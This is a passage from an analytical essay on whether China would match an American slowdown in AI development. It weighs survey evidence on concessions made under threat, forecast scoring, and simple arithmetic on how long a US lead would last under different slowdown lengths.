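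Threats could make a rival's response to a slowdown harder to interpret. In a 2015 Chinese survey, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that most of the reasons a leader might give for a concession in a territorial dispute raised public approval of it, but backing down under American military threats lowered approval. If Washington combined its slowdown with such threats, Beijing might refuse to follow for reasons that had little to do with its ambitions in AI.

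Nobody can score the forecast unless a slowdown takes place, but analysts can make related predictions that will come true or fail by a certain date. For example, they might predict that Beijing will order a leading company to stop releasing its models by the end of June 2027, which would favour the view that China seeks dominance. A common way to score such predictions is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If Beijing gave the order, an analyst who had said 80 percent would score 0.04 and one who had said 20 percent would score 0.64, where lower is better. One prediction proves little, but a few dozen would begin to show whose picture of China was more accurate. A short trial slowdown would test the original forecast directly.

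To apply the same test to the United States, suppose that Chinese companies stopped for six months. American companies might well continue, and some would probably speed up. Americans would attribute this to competition or to doubt that the Chinese had stopped, and few would call it a bid for world domination. They should consider the same explanations for China. Anyone who thinks China is much more likely to speed up needs to name a relevant difference between the two countries. One difference, of circumstance rather than character, is that China is behind. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a government that is behind can have good reason to race while the leader pauses.

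The last check is how much the policy depends on which model of the rival is right. Suppose the American lead is seven months and American companies stop completely for three. If China continues at the pace the Americans had been setting, the lead falls to four months. If China moves twice as fast, the lead falls to one month. A three-month slowdown would therefore preserve a lead under any of the three models, unless China could more than double that pace. If the true lead is only four months, China would catch up after two months at double speed. For a short slowdown, measuring the lead is more useful than arguing about Chinese intentions. A slowdown of a year would use up a seven-month lead even if China did not accelerate, so anyone who proposes one needs either an agreement that China would keep or a reason to think losing the lead would be tolerable.
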